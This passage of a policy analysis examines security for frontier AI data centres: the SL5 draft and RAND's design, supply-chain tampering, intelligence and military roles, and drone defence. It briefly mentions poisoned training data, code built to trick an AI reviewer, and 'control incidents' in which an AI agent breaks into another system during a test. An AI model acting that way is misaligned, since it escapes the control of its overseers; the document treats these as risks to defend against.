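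That is a criticism of the SL5 draft's method of adding stricter rules to a general catalogue. But the two designs mostly serve different needs. Researchers at a training site keep changing both the code and the model, so the site can't freeze its software or give up its fast internal networks.

| | SL5 draft | RAND's design |
|---|---|---|
| Work at the site | Training, research and running models internally | Running finished models |
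| Method | Adds rules to NIST's general catalogue | Builds a special-purpose site with few features |
| Software | Changes after testing and signing | Fixed |
| Data leaving | Capped at the edge of each enclave | One-way links and verified protocols |
| Intended users | Leading AI developers | National security, emergency response and pilot projects |
| Timing | 2028 or 2029 | Possible now with proven technology, according to RAND |

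RAND accepts that the restrictions make its sites unsuitable for general use. Its claim that they are possible now also needs qualifying. The separate technologies exist, but RAND itself recommends beginning detailed design and prototypes, so nobody has yet shown that the parts work together at a useful speed. A small prototype would be a cheap way to test this, and it fits Nevo's proposal to try sites that run models before sites that train them.

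### Parts, chillers and remote access

Tampering in the supply chain threatens both designs. Guo and Tomlinson warn that heavy demand for AI hardware has left its supply chain concentrated and poorly secured. They are particularly concerned about firmware, because malicious firmware can remain after the operating system or disk is replaced. Most servers also contain a small separate computer that lets administrators restart and repair them remotely. Whoever controls that computer has great power over the server, because it can install firmware even when the main system is inaccessible.

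The SL5 draft follows NIST's supply chain guidance. A company must keep a list of its suppliers, assess them continuously, and write its security rules into their contracts and those of their subcontractors. It should buy from more than one supplier where it can. It must also examine hardware for tampering, for example with X-rays and electrical tests, and check that the security features work on a sample of AI chips.

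Testing a sample usually reveals a fault that affects a whole batch, but often misses a few doctored chips. If an attacker tampers with 10 chips in a delivery of 100,000 and the company examines 1,000 at random, it has about a 10 per cent chance of picking at least one of them. If it misses them, the draft's other safeguards would have to limit what the chips could do. Thiergart's team points to the government's Trusted Foundry programme as a source of safer components, but private companies can use it only if they are government contractors.

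Power and cooling equipment gets less attention in both documents. Guo and Tomlinson leave it to a separate federal project. The first version of the SL5 draft has no specific rules for the computers that run chillers or electrical equipment. Neither document yet explains how an operator could prevent an attack like the one on the French supermarkets' fridges.

WilmerHale advises developers to find out, before they buy power, cooling, control and security systems, where each product and its software were designed, made and programmed, who updates and services it, and who ultimately owns the vendor. A chiller built in Ohio may have a controller from one country and software updates from another, so the country on its label is a poor guide to the risk. Developers should also find out which systems can communicate with the outside, and with whom.

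A vendor may want to monitor and repair its equipment remotely. The SL5 draft forbids outside connections to the SL5 Network, but a chiller controller need not be on that network. An operator could therefore follow the draft, protect the weights well, and still let anyone who steals the vendor's password tamper with the cooling. Disconnecting the equipment prevents this but requires more technicians to visit the site. A data diode may be a good compromise, since it lets the vendor receive temperature readings but not send commands. Staff on site would then make any changes.

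Replacing foreign parts is harder for one company than for a government. To shift supply chains away from China, IAPS proposes that the Commerce Department map them with the Department of Homeland Security and the Pentagon. Commerce could then discourage Chinese components through a rule on information technology imports and conditions on its export licences. The mapping seems worth doing first, because banning parts that have no ready substitute would delay construction and might do little for security.

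### Incoming data and distant sites

An air-gapped network still needs data from outside, which may include poisoned training text or code written to trick an AI reviewer. Thiergart and colleagues require the company to hold all outside data in a physically separate staging area until automated detectors have screened it. People then review what the detectors flag. The company records which version of a detector checked which data, so it can rescan the data when detectors improve.

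No detector works reliably against a skilled attacker, as Thiergart's team acknowledges, and human review doesn't make up for this at the scale of AI training. Brown and colleagues report that Qwen2, an older Chinese model, was trained on 7 trillion tokens, or more than 5 trillion words. If detectors flagged just one word in a thousand, a person reading 250 words a minute in normal working hours would need about 190 years to read the flagged words. The draft realistically allows a company to review only a sample, but then only the detectors would check most of the flagged material.

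Thiergart and colleagues don't know whether even two good encryptors would be enough to protect long-distance links against a leading state. They also haven't settled how to provide backups for encryptors that cut the connection when they fail. Cutting the connection protects secrecy, but it lets an attacker stop work at two sites by breaking one device. Guo and Tomlinson add that links between data centres can expose internal networks to public infrastructure, where attackers may intercept the traffic. Microsoft connects some of its sites with dedicated optical fibres, but those fibres still need protection along the whole route.

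The outbound limit affects how developers train their largest models. One campus may not have enough power, so several may need to work on the same model and regularly exchange updates. A full update contains one number for each parameter, so it is about as large as the weights. The limit therefore rules out any link that can carry full updates quickly, because the same link could send out the weights just as quickly.

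The SL5 draft's alternative is to move large files between enclaves on encrypted disks. This can be fast, since a courier who delivers 2 terabytes in six hours averages about 740 megabits a second. But chips that train together normally exchange updates far more often than every six hours. Thiergart's team suggests that some kinds of training might work with one exchange a day, but calls the idea speculative. If it doesn't work, an SL5 developer may have to train each model on a single campus, and an attacker could then stop the training by disabling that site.

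## Why might intelligence agencies take part?

Several gaps in the SL5 draft have the same cause. A private company can't buy the NSA's strongest encryptors, search the CIA's records or learn which supplier a foreign service has infiltrated. The case for involving intelligence agencies starts from gaps like these:

1. The strongest attackers are state services.
2. Most of what anyone knows about their methods is classified.
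3. Companies can't collect that knowledge themselves, and can't run clearance investigations on their staff.
4. So a company that wants protection against these attackers needs help from intelligence agencies.

Belfield (2024) concludes in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* that companies "may need" their state's intelligence and security agencies, especially at the top of SL4 and at SL5. RAND expected much the same for SL5.

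### Does the argument hold?

The first premise is true almost by definition, because RAND defined SL4 and SL5 by what leading states can do. This also limits the argument to threats from those states, so it gives no reason to involve the NSA if a company is worried about criminals, careless staff or a lone arsonist.

The second premise is harder to check because outsiders don't know how much information is withheld from them. Private firms sometimes discover a state's methods first. In 2020 the security company FireEye found that Russian intelligence had tampered with updates to SolarWinds' network management software and used them to enter the systems of FireEye and several federal departments. AI developers now make relevant discoveries too. In 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI found weaknesses in widely used cryptography and reported them to the government. Agencies mostly have an advantage over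 companies in knowing a foreign service's intentions, such as which site it wants to enter and whom it has recruited. They learn this from intercepted messages and informants.

Companies can't gather such material. A company that hacked a foreign intelligence service to study its tools would risk prosecution, and former intelligence officers on its staff must keep the secrets they learned. The part about clearances is also true, but the Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency, which carries out most federal background investigations, is part of the Pentagon and not a member of the intelligence community. Better vetting therefore requires help from the government, but not necessarily from an intelligence agency.

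The conclusion is the weakest step in the argument, because many defences work without knowledge of the attacker's methods. A limit on outbound data slows the theft of weights whichever flaw the thief used to get in. Secret knowledge matters more for problems like recognising a doctored chip that passes ordinary tests, or deciding which of several hundred suppliers to examine first. The argument therefore justifies help with particular problems at sites aiming for SL4 or SL5, but does little to justify a general intelligence presence at every large data centre.

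### What help could look like

Section 4(c) of NSPM-11 already offers partnerships to willing companies. Some forms of help would require an agency to have much more access than others.

| Help | What an agency could add | Access it would need |
|---|---|---|
| Threat warnings | Knowledge of a foreign service's targets and plans | None |
| Joint attack exercises | Techniques that state attackers use | Deep but temporary |
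| Vetting | Checks against government records | Employees' personal details |
| Shared research | Experience with stray signals and tampered hardware | Usually none |
| Technical advice | Lessons from defending classified systems | Building plans and network designs |
| Evaluation of equipment | Specialist laboratories and knowledge of past tampering | Sample products |

Warnings require the least access, but they are hard to deliver well. Suppose the NSA reads a message showing that a foreign service has altered the software in one model of pump controller. If an operator suddenly replaces every such controller, the foreign service may realise that someone is reading its messages. To prevent this, agencies usually remove the details that would reveal the source or brief only people with clearances, but either can make the warning less useful. A warning to "check your cooling suppliers" gives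 an operator little to act on, and a cleared security chief may not be able to tell the engineers why they are replacing the controllers.

The warning also has to reach the company that operates the equipment. Crusoe operates the data halls at Abilene, so if a warning about pumps went only to OpenAI, OpenAI would have to pass it on. A partnership with developers alone would leave out some of the people who most need its warnings.

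Private firms already sell simulated attacks. An agency's team could imitate a particular foreign intelligence service more faithfully, but afterwards it would know the best way into the site. A company would want to agree beforehand on what the team may access and who keeps the report.

### What the NSA does now

The NSA has had a centre for AI security since 2023. General Paul Nakasone, then the agency's director, announced it that September as part of the NSA's Cybersecurity Collaboration Center, which works with private industry, according to Associated Press' *National Security Agency is starting an artificial intelligence security center* (2023). The new centre was to become the focal point for best practices, evaluation methods and risk frameworks, according to the U.S. Army's *AI Security Center to open at National Security Agency*.

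The centre is now called the Super Intelligence Security Center, in line with President Trump's September 2026 order on terminology. It was using the new name by October. Giella (2026) found in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that some agencies still say "AI". The change doesn't appear to have given the centre new powers.

The centre's stated mission is to promote secure AI in national security systems and the defence industrial base (the companies that supply the armed forces). Its page, the NSA's *Super Intelligence Security Center*, also gives a wider goal of defending "the Nation's SI" by working with industry, universities and other agencies. The centre defines its subject as keeping these systems from "learning, doing, and revealing the wrong thing", which covers training data and models as well as the computers they run on.

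Most of the NSA's publicly visible work is advice. It released guidance in May 2025 on protecting the data used to train and operate AI systems, and joined other agencies that December in issuing guidance on adding AI to industrial control systems. Both are relevant to parts of a data centre, but neither covers how to protect an entire campus.

Defence contractors can get more help, because the NSA (2026) offers them free cybersecurity resources through its Collaboration Center. The main services have been non-public threat intelligence, scans for weaknesses visible from outside, and a filter that blocks connections to known malicious internet addresses. These would help against the kind of intrusion that Cathedral's agents carried out at Anthropic, but would do much less for an air-gapped network.

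A developer with a Pentagon contract can probably qualify for NSA support, but a landlord or cooling supplier without one may not. Congress has considered going further. According to GovWin's *Cybersecurity Provisions in the Draft FY 2026 National Defense Authorization Act* (2025), the House's draft of the 2026 defence act authorised NSA support for critical infrastructure as well as contractors, and the Senate's draft included a public-private partnership to protect highly capable AI. The partnerships in NSPM-11 resemble the one in the Senate's draft.

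### The FBI and counter-intelligence

The NSA mainly watches foreign communications. The FBI leads counter-intelligence inside the United States, which means finding and stopping foreign spies. It can question employees, ask a judge for a search warrant, follow a suspect and make arrests. It can also warn a company that one of its engineers has been meeting a foreign intelligence officer, which the company's own background checks would be unlikely to reveal.

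Nothing public suggests that the FBI knew about the listening device at OpenAI before the company's staff found it. The case is therefore better evidence of the bureau's value after a discovery than of its ability to stop an attempt early.

NSPM-11 is meant to bring the FBI in earlier. It directs the bureau and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence to build "deep, proactive" relationships with frontier AI companies, according to *Trump memo pushes national-security agencies to move faster on AI* (DiMolfetta, 2026). A company that knows its local agents is more likely to call them when something looks suspicious. It may still hesitate, because a criminal inquiry can bring subpoenas, publicity and a trial that reveals details of its security.

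### Voluntary advice, October 2026

The clearest recent example of what agencies ask of developers is NIST's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), which NIST's AI centre, the NSA's centre and CISA wrote together. It has ten voluntary practices in five stages:

- **Prepare:** put technical controls in place, and get staff and the organisation ready to respond.
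- **Detect:** monitor for unexpected activity, and secure the monitors themselves.
- **Respond:** keep and analyse evidence, and shut down the unwanted activity.
- **Recover:** check and strengthen containment before restarting the AI agent.
- **Report:** coordinate with those affected, notify the government and share information publicly.

This document deals with "control incidents", in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take, such as breaking into another system during a test. The definition excludes actions that an attacker directed, so it would not cover a foreign service taking over an agent and using it to copy the weights. Some of the practices would still help against such a theft, since a monitor that detects an agent moving data out might also detect a thief doing so. The document is not a data-centre standard and does not cover fences, guards, suppliers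 or cooling.

The NSA "strongly encourage[s]" organisations to adopt the practices. That week, leaders of the new "Super Intelligence Force" took a harder tone, warning AI companies that "delayed notification" of incidents "will not be tolerated" (Stan, 2026, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*). President Trump had just chosen Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, to lead the force (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton to lead*).

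The task force discussed no new laws or rules at its first official meeting, on 15 October. It has until about 12 February 2027 to decide how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, a defence undersecretary, is to build a system for developers to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks. Little is publicly known about thefts, but if the reporting system works, officials at least could learn more. Stan does not describe any penalty for companies that fail to report.

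### What companies have asked for

Developers have asked for some of this help. In its March 2025 submission to the White House for the AI Action Plan, Anthropic proposed classified and unclassified channels for sharing threat intelligence with the intelligence agencies, faster clearances for people in the industry, and new security standards for AI infrastructure. OpenAI's submission that month focused more on a voluntary partnership with the federal government that would also shield developers from state AI laws.

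Anthropic's requests concern secret knowledge and vetting, so they match the argument's stronger premises quite closely. They also benefit the company, because free intelligence lowers its security costs and cleared staff help it win classified contracts. That doesn't make the requests unreasonable, but the fact that a company wants help is weak evidence that every form of it would benefit the public.

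### An agency that also breaks in

The NSA describes its work as covering both foreign signals intelligence and cybersecurity, so it collects flaws in foreign systems and helps to fix flaws in American ones. These two jobs conflict when American and foreign systems use the same product. If the NSA found a flaw in an Nvidia chip, reporting it would protect Colossus 2, but keeping it secret might let the agency break into a data centre in China that runs on smuggled chips.

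This worry has precedents. The NSA kept a flaw in Microsoft Windows for its own use until someone stole EternalBlue, its tool for exploiting the flaw. Criminals and states then used the tool, most famously in the 2017 WannaCry attack, which disrupted British hospitals. An earlier case involved standards more directly. In 2014, NIST withdrew a random-number generator from its cryptographic standards after leaked documents led to reports that the NSA had planted a weakness in it.

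Defenders of the arrangement reply that an agency learns to defend by learning to attack, and that companies lack this expertise. The government also has a formal review for deciding whether to disclose a flaw. The cryptography discoveries of 2026 provide some evidence for the defenders' view. In December the NSA urged a rapid move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Foreign targets can follow that advice too, and will then be harder to spy on. *The NSA's secret scramble to slow down AI* (VandeHei, 2026) reports that the advice came sooner than even the companies had expected.

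One public warning doesn't show how many flaws the NSA has kept secret. A sensible precaution would be for NIST to write a data-centre standard in public, with advice from the NSA, so that outside experts can look for planted weaknesses. Companies could also avoid relying on any single product the NSA recommends.

### From protection to surveillance

What people send to AI models can be more revealing than their emails, so an agency that gets involved to look for foreign hackers might be tempted to monitor users as well.

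The privacy group EPIC (the Electronic Privacy Information Center) raises a related objection to NSPM-11 in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026). The memorandum replaced a Biden-era one whose accompanying framework banned some government uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. EPIC complains that the new memorandum has no such framework. It also objects that the text refers to the privacy and civil liberties of "American citizens", although noncitizens in the country have constitutional rights too. EPIC is criticising how agencies use AI and doesn't discuss site security, but weaker rules on what agencies may do with data make it more important to control what they can reach.

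Several laws limit intelligence work at home:

- The National Security Act of 1947 denies the CIA police powers and any internal security role.
- The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978 generally requires a court order before the government wiretaps someone inside the country for intelligence purposes.
- Executive Order 12333, from 1981, lets intelligence agencies collect information about Americans only under procedures that the Attorney General has approved.
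- The Stored Communications Act of 1986 generally stops companies from handing the contents of customers' messages to the government without legal process. It has exceptions, and how it applies to conversations with a chatbot is less settled.

These laws mostly restrict the collection of information. They don't prevent an agency from advising a company that asks for advice, or from testing a sample chip.

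Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act may give intelligence agencies a way to collect communications through data centres. It lets the government compel American communications companies to help monitor foreigners abroad without a warrant for each target, which also captures messages Americans send to those foreigners. In 2024 Congress extended this duty to many other service providers with access to equipment that carries or stores communications, a description that fits data centre operators. Congress set that version to expire after two years, and it can widen or narrow the duty each time it renews the law.

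The government could therefore seek some users' data whether or not it helps to protect the sites, but security work could give it a second, less formal way to get that data. Most of the help in the table needs no user data. The risk is greatest in joint exercises and in any continuous monitoring of a company's network. A partnership agreement could keep the agency's staff away from customers' data, require a log of everything they open and limit its use to defence. An outside auditor would have to check the log, because users have no way to do so.

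### Advice that nobody can check

Suppose an agency tells an operator to stop buying from a transformer manufacturer and says the reasons are secret. The operator can't tell whether the evidence is good, and the manufacturer can't contest it. If the advice is wrong, the mistake may last for years. Smaller developers already have a similar complaint about the unpublished framework for testing models.

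A data-centre standard could publish its requirements and put the few facts that must stay secret in a classified supplement, checked by cleared reviewers from outside the agency. The usual objection is that publishing everything would teach attackers what the defenders know. That is a good reason to hide sources and particular weaknesses, but a weaker reason to hide requirements. The government publishes its detailed specifications for SCIFs, including how thick the walls should be.

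### Influence over research

The last objection is that agencies that start by guarding a laboratory may end up directing its work. Events in December 2026 are a direct test of this, though accounts of them conflict.

The New York Times, citing unnamed people, reported on 3 December that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic some weeks earlier to pause their cryptography research and to confine any further work to a small team coordinating closely with the agency (relayed by Faisal, 2026, in *NSA Asked OpenAI and Anthropic to Pause Cryptography Research, NYT Reports*). VandeHei also reported that the administration had asked for a pause, but said it was unclear whether every company complied. One fear among intelligence officials was that China could steal the work. Barrett (2026) writes in *NSA says it isn't slowing AI* that the NSA has since pushed back on the reports.

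In a joint statement of 5 December, published by Anthropic (2026), the two companies say that their researchers separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They say that the weaknesses pose no immediate threat to the public, and that the companies promptly told the government and consulted it closely on "what to disclose and when". They have restricted access to the findings and are not publishing their methods. But they defend the testing as best practice, and argue that slowing legitimate research won't stop adversaries from making similar discoveries. The statement doesn't mention a request or announce a pause.

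That last argument would be odd if the companies had fully accepted a pause. The statement does show influence over publication. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) described two attacks that its model helped to find. Those attacks did not affect any system in use, so the danger of the later findings may explain why they were withheld as much as the NSA's involvement does. A responsible researcher might have withheld them without being asked.

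This evidence suggests that close ties lead agencies to ask for a say in research, and that companies can resist at least some of these requests. A company may find it harder to refuse if it depends on the same agencies for contracts, clearances and warnings. VandeHei makes the more troubling claim that the NSA examines unreleased models more thoroughly than the public knows, and that the administration has rejected or pulled back several. He compares this to "a secret regulatory regime", although he thinks the government handled the cryptography findings well. If he is right about the models, developers face decisions with no published test and no clear way to appeal.

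Written terms for a partnership would help. They could state that giving security advice gives an agency no authority over research, and require the agency to put any request for a pause in writing, with an end date and notice to the congressional intelligence committees. Better site security would also weaken one reason to request a pause, which is officials' fear that China will steal a discovery. A developer that can show it can protect the discovery has a much better case for continuing.

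## Why might the armed forces take part?

An NSA warning can help an operator find a doctored pump controller, but stopping a missile takes radar and interceptors, which only the armed forces have. People often conflate four roles when they argue about military involvement, and a good reason for one may not justify the others.

| Role | What exists | What is only proposed |
|---|---|---|
| Own or commission data centres for military use | Classified networks and commercial cloud contracts | New high-security AI facilities |
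| Host private data centres on bases | Army and Air Force leasing programmes | Most of the sites themselves, and a ban on some foreign-made parts |
| Defend private sites against attack | General defence of the country and its airspace | Air defences assigned to particular campuses |
| Claim computing power in an emergency | A general law that puts defence orders first | Rules or plans made for AI computing |

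### Data centres for military use

The Pentagon runs its own classified networks and rents computing capacity. Since December 2022 it has been able to buy cloud services from Amazon, Google, Microsoft and Oracle under a shared arrangement worth up to $9 billion. NSPM-11's computing roadmap is supposed to add new high-security facilities.

The military's role as a customer is the least disputed, because a customer can set whatever security rules it is willing to pay for. This role does little to secure other organisations' sites, including the commercial campuses where developers train the models they supply to the military.

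### Private data centres on bases

The armed forces own a great deal of unused land, and developers are short of land and power. In 2025 the Air Force offered sites at five bases, in Tennessee, California, New Jersey, Arizona and Georgia (Nieberg, 2026, *Army plans to host new commercial data centers*). In April 2026 it offered another 4,700 acres at three installations in Alaska.

In March 2026 the Army chose its first two partners to build data centres on its land. The investment firm Carlyle will negotiate to lease about 1,384 acres at Fort Bliss in Texas, and the data-centre operator CyrusOne about 1,201 acres at Dugway Proving Ground in Utah. According to the U.S. Army's *Army reaches conditional agreement with private industry for hyperscaled data centers* (2026), the companies would finance, build, run and eventually dismantle the sites. The Army expects Fort Bliss to start operating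 in fiscal year 2027 and Dugway in 2029. It can lease the land under section 2667 of Title 10, which lets the military lease out property it wants to keep but doesn't currently need. The leases would last 50 years, and each project should bring in billions of dollars of private investment, according to Bloomberg Law's *Army Taps Private Capital to Build Data Centers on Its Bases* (2026).

The Air Force wants cash rent at market rates, while the Army prefers payment in kind, which could mean electricity, new buildings or access to computing power. An Army spokesman told CoStar that developers could sell the capacity the Army doesn't take (*Pentagon's real estate mission*).

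In November 2026 the Army offered land at nine more bases, including Fort Bragg in North Carolina and Fort Hood in Texas, on 25-year leases that it may extend. Cook (2026) reports in *Map shows Army bases proposed for data center projects* that the Army will accept proposals until 18 January 2027 for power plants, with or without data centres, but will reject any for a data centre alone. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Washington is offering prime military land to tech developers* that a developer must be able to power the base for 14 days if the public grid fails. These terms suggest that the Army mainly wants reliable electricity for its bases and that protecting frontier models is at most a side benefit.

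Putting a data centre on a military base has some security benefit because the base already has a perimeter, controlled gates and armed patrols. Soldiers defending a military installation may also apprehend trespassers and hand them to civilian police, as the U.S. Army's *Interagency land agreement strengthens military border mission* describes for land on the southern border. Perkins Coie's *Legal and Regulatory Considerations for Data Center Development on Federal Land* (2026) explains that federal leases give the landlord agency broader inspection rights than private leases usually do. An agency could use those rights to check security if the lease sets a security standard.

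But a base fence does not stop a bribed engineer, a doctored chip or an intruder on the network. The company's own staff would run the servers, and its customers could be anywhere. The base would also take on some risk, since hundreds of builders and technicians would need access to it.

Some members of Congress doubt that the land is spare. In 2025 the House Armed Services Committee worried that badly planned AI data centres could harm readiness, particularly in dry regions with energy and water problems (Circle of Blue, 2025, *Federal Water Tap, August 25, 2025*). A draft amendment from June 2026 covered physical security incidents, foreign parts and staff security at data centres on military land (House Armed Services Committee, 2026). It also raised the possibility of a "kick out" clause for a site that posed an unacceptable risk to the base or its neighbours. At its session that month,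 the committee rejected data-centre amendments from Democrats (Picon and Davidson, 2026, *House panel rejects data center, offshore drilling amendments to NDAA*). House appropriators later added language to their own defence spending bill requiring scrutiny of data centres proposed for bases (Picon, 2026, *Appropriators weigh in on data centers, minerals loan*).

### The fight over foreign-made parts

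One security rule for these sites did pass the House. Representative Cory Mills, a Florida Republican, persuaded the Armed Services Committee to adopt it in June 2026 as part of the defence bill for fiscal year 2027. It would bar companies that lease military land from installing or operating data-centre equipment containing certain circuit boards, advanced semiconductors, chipsets and other parts that the Pentagon considers a risk because of where they were made.

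The Army objected almost at once. On 5 June, Bloomberg Law's *US Army Warns Lawmakers Draft Legislation Risks Data Center Push* (2026) reported a senior official's anonymous warning that American industry doesn't yet make some of the necessary components, so the limits could make it hard to build the sites at all. The House passed the bill on 22 July with the provision in it. Two days later, Newsmax's *Army Warns House Bill Jeopardizes Data Center Plans* (2026) reported the Army's estimate that the measure could jeopardise more than $1.3 billion in planned private investment.

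That is a small sum in this industry, less than 4 per cent of what Epoch AI thinks Colossus 2 had cost by August. It is also hard to reconcile with the Army's expectation of billions of dollars for each project, unless only part of the investment is at risk. The figure is best read as an interested party's estimate, since the Army wants the computing power and electricity these deals would bring.

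The provision's supporters have interests too. The Printed Circuit Board Association of America, whose members would gain from a ban on Chinese boards, praised Mills and said American makers "stand ready" to build secure supply chains, according to Quesada's *Cory Mills Unveils Amendment Protecting Military Installations From Chinese Components* (2026). The security concern is still real. *Securing the Stack* (2026), a study of threats to AI infrastructure by the American Security Project, a think tank, lists Chinese companies that supply American technology companies with circuit boards, optical transceivers and, more recently, liquid cooling.

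The ban's weakness is that it would apply only on military land. A developer that can't get an American circuit board could lease private land a few miles away and build the same data centre with the same Chinese parts. Any tampered part would then still be in the country, but without a military base's security around it. An Army official quoted by Federal News Network complained that the rule would drive companies away from "secure federal land". Congress could avoid this by phasing the ban in as American substitutes become available, or by applying it to sites off military land as well.

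Negotiators from the two chambers released a compromise text of the defence bill on 8 December 2026, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026). That text replaces the House's version, so the ban will take effect only if the compromise includes it and becomes law.

### Missiles, drones and soldiers

Private guards can't defend a data centre against a missile. Even a slow attack drone, flying at about 180 km/h, covers its last 10 kilometres in 200 seconds. Guards who meet the SL5 draft's five-minute response time would arrive after the explosion, and they wouldn't have a weapon that could have stopped the drone.

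American data centres could also be attacked, even though they are far from Iran. In June 2025 Ukraine used small drones launched from trucks parked nearby to attack Russian air bases, including one more than 4,000 km from Ukraine. A foreign intelligence service could try the same against a data centre in Tennessee, and a domestic extremist could attack one with a hobby drone and a home-made bomb.

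An operator may watch for drones, though some ways of detecting them intercept radio signals and can break wiretapping law. It generally may not bring one down. Federal law treats a drone as an aircraft, so shooting at one can be a serious crime, and jamming its radio link is illegal as well. Congress has made exceptions for a limited set of public bodies:

- The Pentagon may disable drones that threaten certain military facilities and assets.
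- The Departments of Justice and Homeland Security may protect certain federal sites, major events and other places that the law lists.
- The Energy Department may protect some nuclear sites.
- State and local police gained a similar power in December 2025, through the SAFER SKIES Act, which was part of the defence act for 2026. Officers need federal training and must use approved equipment.

None of these exceptions lets a company's own guards fire at a drone. The last exception matters most for a private campus, because the police can protect critical infrastructure and are likely to be nearby. They still need the equipment, and jamming does not stop a drone that steers itself or is controlled through an optical fibre.

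The Posse Comitatus Act of 1878 generally forbids using the armed forces to enforce civilian law unless the Constitution or Congress allows it. Congress has made some exceptions, most importantly the Insurrection Act, and the ban doesn't cover National Guard members under a governor's command. The act doesn't restrict air defence, because shooting down an enemy missile is national defence, not law enforcement. But it does make soldiers a poor choice for everyday guard duty at a private site, which mostly involves stopping trespassers, searching vehicles and detaining thieves.

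No public plan assigns air defences to a particular private AI campus. The closest plan is the national missile shield that President Trump ordered in January 2025, now called Golden Dome, which is meant to protect critical infrastructure as well as people. It is still under development.

### The line drawn for nuclear plants

US regulators have already decided that nuclear power companies need not protect their reactors specifically against enemy attack. In the 1960s an opponent of the Turkey Point reactors in Florida argued that the owner should have to protect them against an attack from Cuba. The Atomic Energy Commission disagreed. In 1967 it adopted 10 CFR 50.13, under which applicants for a licence for any power reactor need not provide design features or other measures specifically against attack or sabotage by "an enemy of the United States", whether a foreign government or another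 person. A federal appeals court upheld the rule in 1968.

The commission reasoned that defending the country is the military's job, that it was impractical for any civilian industry to protect itself against the full range of modern weapons, and that licensing hearings would otherwise have to examine secret defence plans. Plant owners must still be able to defeat a "design basis threat", a defined level of attack that includes one by a small, well-armed and well-trained group, possibly with help from an insider. The military deals with anything beyond that.

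The reasoning about weapons also applies to AI sites. Cloud companies, like electricity companies, cannot run missile batteries, and 99 separately owned air defences would endanger everyone who flies. However, the wording of the nuclear rule is a poor fit for AI. An attack by a foreign state is a remote possibility at a nuclear plant, where the owner worries more from day to day about gangs or disgruntled employees. For frontier models, foreign states are the main reason for having strict guidelines. A rule that excused operators from planning for hostile acts by foreign governments would excuse them from SL4 and SL5 altogether, including protection against hacked servers and bribed technicians.

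It would be better to divide responsibility for defending AI sites by the means of attack than by who sent the attacker. The operator would handle intruders, insiders, tampered equipment and hacking, even when a state is behind them, with government help where only the government has the necessary knowledge. The armed forces would handle missiles and military drones. Small commercial drones fall in between, because an operator can put nets over its transformers and spread out its chillers, but someone with legal authority has to bring the drone down.

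Since 2009, designers of new American reactors have had to assess what would happen if a large airliner hit the plant, and show that the design limits the damage without extraordinary efforts by the staff. They don't have to provide a way to shoot the airliner down. Regulators could similarly require an AI site to show that one explosion wouldn't destroy all its cooling, which would also help protect it against arson and accidents.

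### Claiming computing power in an emergency

In a war or a major cyberattack, the government might want more AI computing than it has under contract. The Defense Production Act of 1950 lets the president require companies to accept defence orders and fill them before other customers' orders. It covers services as well as goods, so it could plausibly apply to computing time. Most of the act expires unless Congress keeps renewing it, and nobody has tested in court whether the government could use it to take over a large part of an AI campus.

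House bill H.R. 5927 would extend the act's authority to designated AI infrastructure projects, according to the American Security Project. The bill's title, the Securing Reliable Power for Advanced Technologies Act, suggests that it is more about supplying the sites with electricity than obtaining computing from them.

Even if the government seized the chips, it couldn't run classified programs in a hall that wasn't accredited for them, and moving software and data to unfamiliar machines would take time. Some existing customers would also lose service, because only about 1 per cent of data-centre capacity is available, according to the American Security Project. The Army's plan to take its rent in computing power avoids some of these problems, because both sides can agree in advance on what the Army gets. Airlines have had a similar deal with the Pentagon for decades, promising aircraft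 for emergencies in return for peacetime business. A contract of this kind for AI sites could specify which halls the military would use, and require staff clearances and handover rehearsals before an emergency.

### The case for military protection

The American Security Project bases its argument on "continuity of compute", the idea that AI data centres should keep running through attacks and accidents. Federal agencies have recorded more than 440 "high-impact" uses of AI, in which the output is the main basis for decisions that significantly affect people or national security. More than half of agencies are adopting AI agents that act without a person directing each step. Power companies, banks and hospitals are adopting them too, so a strike on one large site might interrupt many services at once. No federal agency is responsible for leading the response, because AI data centres fall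 under several critical infrastructure sectors instead of having their own.

The argument shows why the public has a stake in these sites that their owners don't fully share, but it gives less reason to involve the armed forces. The study's main remedy is to make AI data centres the seventeenth critical infrastructure sector under CISA, a civilian agency, with minimum security standards and mandatory incident reports. The study also finds that Americans are more likely than foreign agents to carry out physical attacks on domestic sites, so most of the problem is one for the police.

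Its other remedy is spare capacity. A fully fault-tolerant data centre duplicates everything, including power, cooling and AI hardware, and the most important systems should have copies hundreds of miles apart. That is hardly practical for the largest training campuses, because a second Colossus 2 would cost at least $35.8 billion. Air defence would be far cheaper, as a new Patriot battery costs about $1.1 billion including its missiles, according to the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. The case for military protection is therefore strongest for the few campuses that nobody could replace quickly, and weak for ordinary sites whose work can move elsewhere.

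American-owned sites abroad are harder to protect. The Gulf strikes showed that they may be the first to be hit, and OpenAI's partners have active or planned sites in countries such as Norway and Japan. Yet the American Security Project points out that no legal framework sets out what protection the United States owes them. An American battery on foreign soil would need the host country's consent, and an attack on it could draw the United States into a war.

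### Scarce interceptors and clearer targets

A Patriot battery for each of the 99 AI data centres in Epoch AI's survey would cost roughly $109 billion, and the Army couldn't get that many even if Congress paid. In 2025 it had about 15 Patriot battalions worldwide, each with only a few batteries. The fighting of 2026 then exposed what the Senate Appropriations Committee's *Explanatory Statement for the Department of Defense Appropriations Bill, 2027* calls the "insufficient depth of U.S. munitions stocks". Any battery assigned to a data centre would be unavailable to protect troops or cities elsewhere. Weapons against small drones are cheaper and less scarce, and small drones are the more likely threat.

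Military involvement can also make an attack on a site easier to justify. Under the law of war, a building is a lawful target if its nature, location, purpose or use makes an effective contribution to military action, and if destroying it offers a definite military advantage. A data centre used to plan air strikes probably meets that test even if most of its customers are civilians, whereas one that serves only shops and schools does not. The attacker must still take precautions and may not cause civilian harm that is excessive compared with the military advantage.

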